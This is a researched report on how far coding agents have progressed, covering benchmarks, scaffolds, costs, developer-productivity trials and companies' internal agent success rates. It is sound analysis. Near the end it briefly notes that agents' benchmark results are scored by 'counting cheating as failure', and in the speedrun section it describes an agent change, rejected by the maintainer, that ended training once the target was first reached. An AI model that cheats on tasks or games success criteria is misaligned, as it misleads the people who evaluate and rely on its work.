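Dropping one model, Muse Wonder Full, reverses the result, because the other four all average between 58.7% and 62.5%. A programmer choosing among the leading models in a given month may therefore gain more from a better scaffold than from a better model. Models two years apart differ far more, so a comparison of 2023 and 2025 models should look more like the first row.

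Some of the scaffold effect comes from grading rules rather than differences in ability. The restaurant task requires the answer to name the files that support it. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts in Codex failed only because they didn't do this, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues dropped the rules about naming sources and using outdated information, Codex rose from fourth place to first.

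### What changed inside the models

Reinforcement learning is the best-supported explanation for why the models themselves improved. For code, the model attempts a task many times, software tests each attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This requires many tasks whose results software can check. Parsewave, which helped build ShellBench, uses the same process to make training tasks for leading AI laboratories.

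Bengio and colleagues report that the gains of 2025 came largely without larger training runs. On FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark with easily verified answers, the best score rose from about 10% to 25% between January and October. The limited role of larger training runs fits OpenAI's data, which show that its models had improved little at predicting text.

Both findings are circumstantial, since companies increased the computing power used per answer in the same months. A direct test would require training one model with and without reinforcement learning and running both versions in the same scaffold on the same budget, which outsiders can't do with a frontier model.

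Practice with tools probably matters too. In the failed runs that Kwa and colleagues read, o1 got stuck repeating a useless action far less often than GPT-4. One would expect training on long tasks to reduce this kind of repetition, although general improvement could do the same.

If models learn to use particular tools, they should do worse with unfamiliar ones. ShellBench gives mixed evidence for this. All three OpenAI models scored lowest in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, where they made 144% to 184% more tool calls than their own averages. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 8.2 points below its mean there. But Claude Opus 5.5 also did slightly worse in Claude Code than elsewhere, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and both DeepSeek models scored highest there.

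The case is weaker for longer context, which lets a model consider more text at once. Claude 2 failed about 95% of the SWE-bench tasks even when Jimenez and colleagues gave it only the files it needed. Agents can also avoid the limit by searching for the relevant part of a file. Longer context should help an agent remember the earlier steps of a long run, but more text isn't always useful. In ShellBench, Pi, a leaner scaffold than Claude Code, had a slightly higher average score while using an average of 192,000 input tokens per run, compared with Claude Code's 500,000.

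### What an attempt costs

Most agents score higher with a larger budget, so a score is incomplete unless the budget is reported with it. Eleven of the 12 models in ShellBench did better at their highest effort level than at their lowest. The exception, Gemini 4 Carbon, lost 4 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.8% to 48.9%, well above the 38.3% that the generally stronger Claude Opus 5.5 scored at low effort. The three leading models gained only 3 to 4 points.

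A user can also pay for more attempts. In ShellBench, a single attempt succeeded 44.4% of the time on average, and at least one of three attempts succeeded 61.2%. Extra attempts help only if someone can identify a correct one, which is easier for code with good tests than for most other work.

Cheaper models make this strategy more attractive. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts at an estimated $1.10 each, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% at $0.19, so one Astra attempt costs about as much as five or six with Sol. Costs vary even more in the coding results of Zheng and colleagues. GLM 5.1 in a scaffold called nanobot cost about $2.18 per solved task, while the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Hermes Agent cost about $0.13 and solved more tasks.

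Increasing the token budget eventually stops helping. METR quadrupled Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. Time-horizon charts also omit the cost of the runs. If costs grow faster than task length, agents become less competitive with people even as their time horizons lengthen.

### The expenditure horizon

In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure for comparing agents and people by cost. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person below that budget and less above it. The measure assumes that agents run out of good ideas sooner than people do, because otherwise there might be no such budget.

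METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026, in 82 steps. According to an earlier note by METR (2026), AI agents set four of the recent records.

The price of human progress is a rough estimate. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 24 hours on each of six improvements, which together sped up training by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per percentage point. METR also had a language model judge the effort behind every contribution, then scaled its figures up because it had underestimated those six. That gave about 16 hours per 1%, which METR priced at $150 an hour and rounded to $2,500. If g(x) is the agent's speed-up in per cent after it has spent x dollars, its expenditure horizon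 E satisfies

$$g(E)=\frac{E}{2500}$$

Six models started from the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and experiments over five days. Because training times vary by chance, METR reran each reported improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no confirmed progress, so their horizon is $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, matching the human rate up to a speed-up of about 1.3%.

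| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The dollar figures depend heavily on the human estimate, and one of them exceeds the $10,000 that METR allowed for a run. The comparison also includes computing costs for the agents but only labour costs for the humans. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs because METR gave each agent constant access to 32 graphics processors. METR doubts that a more efficient scaffold would change the horizons much.

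Only part of the progress was useful. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but rejected a change by Opus 4.8 that ended training when the model being trained first reached the target. Most of the other changes were small adjustments to settings.

The two zeros are the most informative evidence about cause. GPT-5 had the same scaffold and budget as Opus 4.8 but made no real progress at any spending level up to $10,000. On this problem, at least, a larger budget didn't make up for a weaker model.

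### Marcus's case for symbolic tools

In May 2026, Marcus argued that much of the recent advance probably came from adding symbolic tools, such as code interpreters, verification and harnesses, rather than from larger models. Symbolic tools follow explicit rules, unlike the neural network that produces the text. Marcus takes their success as support for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic tools.

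He is right that tools can matter a great deal. Without them, a model can't run a test or see an error message, and GPT-4 Turbo's low score without SWE-agent shows how much this limits it. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes a similar gap outside coding. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 73.7% of a set of Mac tasks in OpenClaw, but 39.2% when it had only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The advantage came mostly from ready-made recipes for common chores, and OpenClaw had no advantage on tasks without a recipe.

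A tool available at both the start and the end of a period can't by itself explain the growth in between. GPT-4o and GPT-5 used the same tools on the start-ups' code, yet their scores were far apart. METR's comparison weakens the argument for elaborate harnesses in particular, since Opus 4.5 did as well in a bare loop as in Claude Code. It isn't evidence against basic tools, because the bare loop also lets the agent run commands.

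Marcus has a better case if verification during training counts as tool use. Tests are symbolic programs, and reinforcement learning on code depends on them to decide which attempts to reward. Bengio and colleagues agree with him that larger training runs weren't the main source of the gains. But the training produces a better neural network, which keeps its advantage when someone moves it to a different scaffold. "Tools rather than scaling" leaves out this third possibility, which best fits the experiments.

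### How far the causal claim holds

The claim that better models enabled autonomous coding is well supported if it means they were necessary. GPT-4o failed more than 96% of the tasks on private code even with a working scaffold. The evidence that better models were enough on their own is poor, because even a strong model needs a way to act, and GLM 5.1 lost most of its score because of the format of its answers.

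It may not be possible to divide credit exactly among models, tools and budgets. Reasoning models are better partly because they use more computing power per answer, so a new model often comes with a larger budget. Companies also tune their scaffolds to their own models. Better models can also improve the scaffolds. In one test by Zheng and colleagues, a DeepSeek model repeatedly rewrote GenericAgent, and the revised version scored 3 to 7 points higher with all three models. This result probably overstates the gain, since the rewriting used feedback from the same tasks as the final test.

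All of these experiments also have the agent work alone by design, whether it succeeds 4% of the time or 80%. The results can explain why more unattended runs now succeed, but they don't show how often a programmer needs to see an agent succeed before leaving it alone with real code.

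## Effects of AI tools on developers' output

An agent that solves more tasks doesn't necessarily save programmers time, because someone still has to describe each task, wait for the result, check it and fix any mistakes. To measure the time saved, researchers have to run experiments on people. The best-known experiment found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

### METR's trial of early 2025

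*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 developers who contribute regularly to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real issues to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each issue, so developers did not choose which issues allowed it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

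One issue was a bug in a program that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", the program returned the extra exclamation marks as separate sentences. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the developer to work without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

The developers completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The trial measured the change in time:

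$$S=\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}}-1$$

Becker and colleagues estimated that issues in the AI group took 19% longer to complete, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They used a regression that adjusts for difficulty because the developers had forecast slightly longer times for the issues assigned by chance to that group. The raw averages, without this adjustment, show a 34% increase.

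Nobody had expected this. The table converts the forecasts and the result into minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Whose estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' belief after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated reasonably well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they were wrong about how AI would affect those times, and using it for months barely changed their minds.

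### Why AI may have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that the projects' contributors had never written down. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. AI slowed them down more on issues they knew well, where they presumably needed the least help.

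In screen recordings of 74 issues, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. Waiting took only 4% of their time, and reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9%. They were also idle somewhat more often.

Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they were slowed down about as much as the rest, and Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. They also found evidence that the developers had not cheated or used outdated models. The sample is too small to show how much any single factor mattered.

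Some developers reported that working with AI took less effort. That could partly explain why they felt faster, because an hour of checking AI-generated code may seem shorter than an hour of writing code.

The result applies to a narrow group. Becker and colleagues warn against extending it to new projects or unfamiliar code, where they think AI could help substantially. They also asked for issues that would take at most two hours, which excludes longer tasks. With only 16 developers, the confidence interval nearly reaches zero, so the true slowdown may have been slight. Even so, the 20% time saving that developers perceived lies well outside the interval.

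### Trials that found gains

Other randomised trials found that AI made programmers faster. In one by Peng and colleagues (2023), developers with GitHub Copilot were 56% faster at writing a basic web server in JavaScript. They wrote it from scratch and could see the tests it had to pass. Becker and colleagues object that few programmers do work like this, and that the models' training data probably included many such servers.

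A trial at Google by Paradis and colleagues used a harder, more realistic task. According to *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), 96 engineers took part, and the AI could complete code, adapt pasted code and turn plain-language requests into code. Engineers were 21% faster with the AI, though the researchers still chose the task.

The largest trial covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports the average gain as 26%, concentrated among junior developers. Senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing. METR recruited only developers like these, so the two trials' headline results conflict less than they appear to.

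The studies also measured different things. Trials in ordinary workplaces often count lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes) or pull requests, all of which can rise without more work getting done. In METR's data, developers who could use AI took 19% longer to finish tasks but wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work, so counting lines would have made the slowdown look like a gain.

These trials mostly tested tools that suggest code, whereas an agent can take on a whole task. RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* summarises an experiment with 20 experienced Copilot users who had never used an agent. They completed 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent OpenHands and 25% with Copilot. Participants used AI in both cases, so the experiment can't show whether either tool is better than working without AI.

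### The follow-up and the developers who stayed away

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Trial and developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
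|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The swing from +19% to −18% can't be confidently credited to better models and agents, because both of the later intervals include zero and METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the change. METR does think AI now speeds these developers up, and wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026) that newer models seem to cause "material acceleration".

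The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20 hours alone. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier.

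Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for 30% of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 15% of the total time. If the developer leaves out of the trial half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving will be about 9%. If they leave out all of them, it will be zero. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds.

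Some developers also failed to finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of theirs. If developers gave up on the slowest of these tasks, work without AI would look faster than it was. Agents made the time spent on a task harder to record, because a developer can work on something else while an agent runs.

Better models make METR's experiments harder to run. As AI saves more time, developers lose more by giving it up, and METR has to pay them more to work without it. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole study would stop them from picking which tasks to include, but even more people would refuse to join, and the results would be less precise.

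METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave every participant AI, so nobody had to work without it. Participants were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and spent up to eight hours making a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design directly measures the benefit of a newer model, but it can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. The study also covers only one task, which has a clear numerical goal.

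### How much faster developers feel

Surveys are much cheaper to run than trials. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

The gap makes sense if people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in a tenth of the usual time, but the display adds little value because it wasn't worth building by hand.

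Respondents also recalled that in March 2025, in the middle of METR's first trial, AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. This doesn't directly contradict the trial, because they were different people answering a different question. But they too were estimating AI's effect on their own work, which the trial's developers had misjudged by about 40 percentage points.

METR's own staff, who knew about that error, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and keen users may have been more likely to respond. Seven respondents gave answers of ten times or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change.

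Companies' surveys of their own staff have similar problems. METR gave little weight to the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, partly because of its wording and small sample, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

With records of what agents did, researchers don't have to rely on developers' memory, but they still have to guess how long the work would have taken by hand. METR (2026) analysed transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimated that Claude Code cut the time they needed by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks where they used it. The researcher who did the analysis treats this as a soft upper bound, since people give AI the tasks that suit it.

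### A company that set out to double its output

Workplace records cover far more people and months than any trial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

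The company reached its goal. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of that rise is an effect of AI, because anything else that changed at the company would be part of it. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and compared that change with their colleagues' output in the same months. In simplified notation, their preferred model is

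$$\log y_{it}=\alpha_i+\delta_t+\beta_1 A_{it}+\beta_2\log(1+L_{i,t-1})+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Here y is the number of pull requests by developer i in month t. The term α is that developer's usual level, and δ captures whatever affected everyone that month. A is 1 if the developer used AI that month and 0 otherwise, L is the number of lines AI had written for them by the end of the previous month, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

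Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%, and further gains came with accumulated use. The researchers' main estimate is that the two effects together had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Two other methods, which compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet started using AI, gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues think these methods miss much of an effect that grows over time.

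The growth could help explain METR's first result, since a trial of a few months would miss most of it. But developers who produce more also accumulate more AI-written lines, so accumulated use is partly a consequence of output. AI also raised output more in newer projects, by 44% in those created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The older projects resemble the mature ones in METR's trial.

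The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes also rose, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

He and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of better models but could not. They checked for jumps in output after three Claude releases, then repeated the check with an invented release in August 2025. The invented release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Output was rising anyway as developers used AI more, so these records can't show how much of the increase came from better models.

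Much of the added work fell on reviewers, whose load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which suggests no sudden drop in quality, but reversals don't measure slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain. The company had many new projects and no limit on AI spending, so He and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound for the industry.

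### From lines of code to releases

A pull request is still an intermediate step, because users benefit only when software reaches them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

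| What they counted | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain in commits, 180%, shrinks to 30% by the time software is ready for release. Demirer and colleagues explain this with bottlenecks: AI writes code faster, but people still review it, combine it and decide when to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code and the human effort that follows, which means that more code is a poor replacement for that effort. If C is the amount of code, H is the human effort and the two have equal weight, output is

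$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 C^{-3}+\tfrac12 H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Output is 1 when both inputs are 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and no amount of code can raise it more than 26% above its starting level unless people also do more. This single-step version is simpler than the researchers' model, which chains several steps together, but it shows why a seventeen-fold rise in lines of code can yield so few extra releases.

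The estimate for pull requests is far above the 1.46 of He and colleagues. This may be partly because it compares AI users with developers from a year earlier. That keeps people who secretly use AI out of the comparison group, but any unrelated rise in activity over the year would count as an effect of AI. Demirer and colleagues checked for this sort of bias by applying their method to coding tools without AI.

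They also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data leave out software that companies build for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit.

A Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton uses records from more than 700 companies up to March 2026. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23% after companies introduced agents, but the rate at which they completed planned tasks and features did not change significantly. This doesn't rule out a small gain, but it makes a doubling of output unlikely. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average review time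 rose from about 7 days to 10.5.

### Shares of code written by AI

Companies usually advertise a different number, the share of their code that AI wrote. Google's figure has risen from 25% to 50% and then to 75%, and Anthropic's had passed 80% by May 2026. Both companies calculate their own figures and decide what counts as written by AI.

Independent counts are lower, though they cover different code. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in public Python code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) instead looks for traces that AI tools leave in pull requests.

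| Share | What it covers | Who attributed it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | Code merged at Anthropic | Anthropic |
| About 90% | Pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied | The company, with its own label |
| 29% | Python functions by developers in the US | Daniotti and colleagues, with a classifier |
| 17% | Pull requests in open-source AI projects | Researchers, from visible traces |
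| 10.8% | Pull requests at over 700 companies | Chen and Stratton, counting agents' work only |

None of these methods is fully reliable. A classifier can mistake a person's code for a model's, and a developer who pastes in a chatbot's answer may leave no trace of it. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) warns that indirect signals produce both false positives and false negatives.

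Even an accurate figure for AI's share of code is a poor measure of output. A rise in that share at Google from 25% to 75% could mean that the company's total code tripled while engineers wrote as many lines by hand as before, or that the total stayed the same and handwritten code fell by two-thirds. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI's share of pull requests reached about 90%, while their main estimate of the gain in output was 46%.

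A high share of AI-written code doesn't require autonomy either. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete raised the number of lines of code by 228%. If developers kept writing as many lines themselves and AI wrote all the extra ones, AI's share would be about 70%, even though a person had accepted every suggestion. According to Infobae, METR heard in the autumn of 2026 that research at Anthropic still advanced mainly through people working with AI rather than through fully autonomous contributions.

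## How well coding agents do on real work

In 2026, METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by AI agents and say whether they would merge them. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the automatic tests.

That figure already allows for strict reviewing. The maintainers also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore measures agents against 68% instead of 100%, so an approval rate of 34% counts as half the human level.

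The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't do what the issue asked, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. Code quality is partly a matter of taste, but the first two reasons mean that the tests had missed a fault.

If maintainers would merge only half of the passing patches, a score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified corresponds to usable fixes for about 40% of the tasks. This estimate is rough because the rejection rate is an average over older and newer agents. The agents also got only one try, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch after reading the reviewer's comments. An agent with a supervisor could also revise its patch, so METR's result is evidence about unattended work in particular.

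The maintainer of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, judged agents somewhat more favorably in a test by METR. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that he thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though he found few of them very original.

### Pull requests in public projects

The AIDev dataset contains more than 456,000 public GitHub pull requests from five coding agents, including Codex, Devin and Claude Code, which is far more work than a panel of reviewers could cover. Maintainers accepted the agents' requests less often than people's, even though the agents' changes were structurally simpler.

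Acceptance rates are a poor way to rank the agents, because the products open pull requests at different moments. GitHub's Copilot agent opens a draft pull request when it starts work, so its failures are counted. Codex shows the user the finished change first, and a user who dislikes it can drop it without opening a pull request. Suppose both agents succeed on 50 of 100 tasks, and Codex's users drop 40 of its 50 failures. Copilot's acceptance rate is then 50%, while Codex's is 50 out of 60, or 83%.

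People also choose which issues to give an agent. If they keep the hard ones for themselves, the agent's acceptance rate will be higher than it would be on typical issues. In a small project, the person who accepts the change may also be the one who asked for it, and their approval is much easier to get than a stranger's.

### OpenAI's record of its own agents

A company that runs its own agents can also record the attempts that never became pull requests. OpenAI used such records for the estimates it published in November 2026. Between March and October, its agents' unassisted success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

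According to a September post by OpenAI on the same subject, an AI classifier, itself an agent, judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish, which could bias the rate in either direction. For example, if a researcher gives up on a failed attempt without comment, the classifier may be unable to tell what happened, and excluding the task makes the agents look better than they are.

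The two posts also define success differently. The September post counted a task as a success even if a person had stepped in, which happened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months. The November figures count only unassisted successes. If half of all successes in October had still involved help, the overall success rate on these longer tasks would have been about 70%, twice the unassisted rate. This is only a guide to how much the definition matters, because OpenAI changed its method between the posts.

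OpenAI also announces in the September post that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An unassisted success rate of 35% on tasks of at most one working day doesn't contradict the announcement, because the definition allows for human direction and sets no success rate. But "can" evidently means that the system succeeds some of the time, with help.

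### Which kinds of work succeed

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The highest and lowest rates below cover 1 August to 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Three of the other rates come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), and two from a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

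| Type of work | Success without human intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The types that consist mainly of writing software are in the lower half of the table. This counts somewhat against the claim that models can code autonomously, since these are OpenAI's own agents working on OpenAI's code. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the rates don't separate tasks by length. Checking on a training run is probably a shorter job than changing the software that serves a model to millions of users, and agents do worse on longer jobs of every kind.

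Other signs support the high rate for technical questions. OpenAI says that attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours where several teams helped researchers fix their experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer requests in a main internal channel for technical help, and as far as OpenAI knows, they haven't moved to another channel staffed by people. A researcher who gets a bad answer from an agent can still ask a colleague, so the decline suggests that the answers are usually good enough.

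### How the mix of tasks could raise the rate

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% isn't a clean measure of how much the models improved. The September post shows that the mix of work was changing. Agents did more of every kind of work between January and August, and OpenAI singles out notable growth in technical help and monitoring training runs, the two types with the highest success rates.

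A shift in the mix of tasks can greatly change the overall success rate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and neither rate changes. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of their work, and coding makes up the rest, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%.

OpenAI also says that researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. Two tasks that would each take a person three hours can differ a lot in difficulty, so if researchers moved on to harder ones as the models improved, the published rates would understate the improvement. Separating these effects would require comparing the same type and length of work in March and October. Changes in the mix of tasks are unlikely to explain the whole rise, since models also made large gains in 2026 on benchmarks whose tasks stayed the same.

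An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth having if a failed attempt takes little of the researcher's time or effort. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The trade was hypothetical, so the answers are better evidence of enthusiasm than of output. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' judgement.

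Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights the tasks by how long people would need for them, and some of the ratings come from Claude. The 26% is a share of all the work, so it isn't comparable to OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. A company could raise Anthropic's measure by delegating more, even if its agents failed as often as before.

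In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the engineer is an approver, which puts Claude one step below full autonomy.

### Minutes at work and hours on benchmarks

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* challenges the long time horizons most directly. It estimates 80% horizons for real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, based on OpenAI's data and a similar chart that Google DeepMind released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

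Naam estimates the 80% time horizons of current models using a rule of thumb that links the ECI to METR's time horizons. The estimate is roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times the real figure. Naam thinks the benchmark charts misrepresent real work.

Lee partly blames the fact that benchmark tasks are clearly defined. At work, he points out, the goal can change along the way, and sometimes it isn't clear what needs doing.

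Part of the gap arises because METR and OpenAI define human time differently. METR's times are for someone new to the code, whereas OpenAI's estimates are presumably for a researcher who knows it. In METR's comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and dividing Naam's 33-fold gap by those numbers leaves a gap of 1.8 to 6.6 times. Naam allows for a factor of up to ten, which would leave a gap of about three times. However, METR's comparison covered only four tasks, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

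Another reply is that people at work often ask for things badly. A benchmark's designers try to make sure that every task has a solution and that the description is sufficient, but a researcher may type a vague request or ask for something that can't be done. If a share u of requests is impossible, and the agent succeeds at a share s of the others, its overall success rate is

$$p=(1-u)\,s$$

To reach 80% overall, the agent has to succeed at 89% of the possible requests when one in ten requests is impossible, and at all of them when one in five is.

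The effect on the 80% horizon is considerable. One can draw METR's type of curve through OpenAI's two success rates for October, then repeat the calculation on the assumption that some of the requests were impossible:

| Impossible requests | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes |
| One in ten | 26 minutes |
| One in five | 44 minutes |

Naam's figure for OpenAI already includes an adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools, so it matches the first row of the table only by coincidence. He says the size of the adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much, and the table supports this to some extent, since even 44 minutes is far less than nine hours.

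Success rates also depend on which tasks researchers give to agents. A researcher who can fix something in ten minutes will often do it themselves, because explaining it to an agent takes nearly as long. The short tasks that agents receive may therefore include many that someone has already tried and failed to do. This would lower the success rate on short tasks, which mostly determines the 80% horizon. But researchers also stop delegating tasks once they learn that agents tend to get them wrong, which would raise the success rate. I know of no way to tell from the published rates which effect is larger.

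The gap looks smaller at a 50% success rate. The curve through OpenAI's October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. METR's June figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure, was about 11 hours, or 5 times as long. Press reports in November described recent models finishing tasks of about a working week, or 18 times as long. The gap between maintainers and contractors is also 5 to 18 times, so familiarity with the code could explain the whole gap at this success rate, but with so few data the match may be luck.

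Naam is right to warn against treating METR's hours as hours of work that someone can hand over to an AI. But calling the charts wrong for that reason goes too far, since METR gives much the same warning. It says its horizons apply mainly to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A factor of 33 is about one and a half orders of magnitude. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also accepts that its models do worse on work assigned by employees than on METR's original tasks, and that people disagree about what the difference means.

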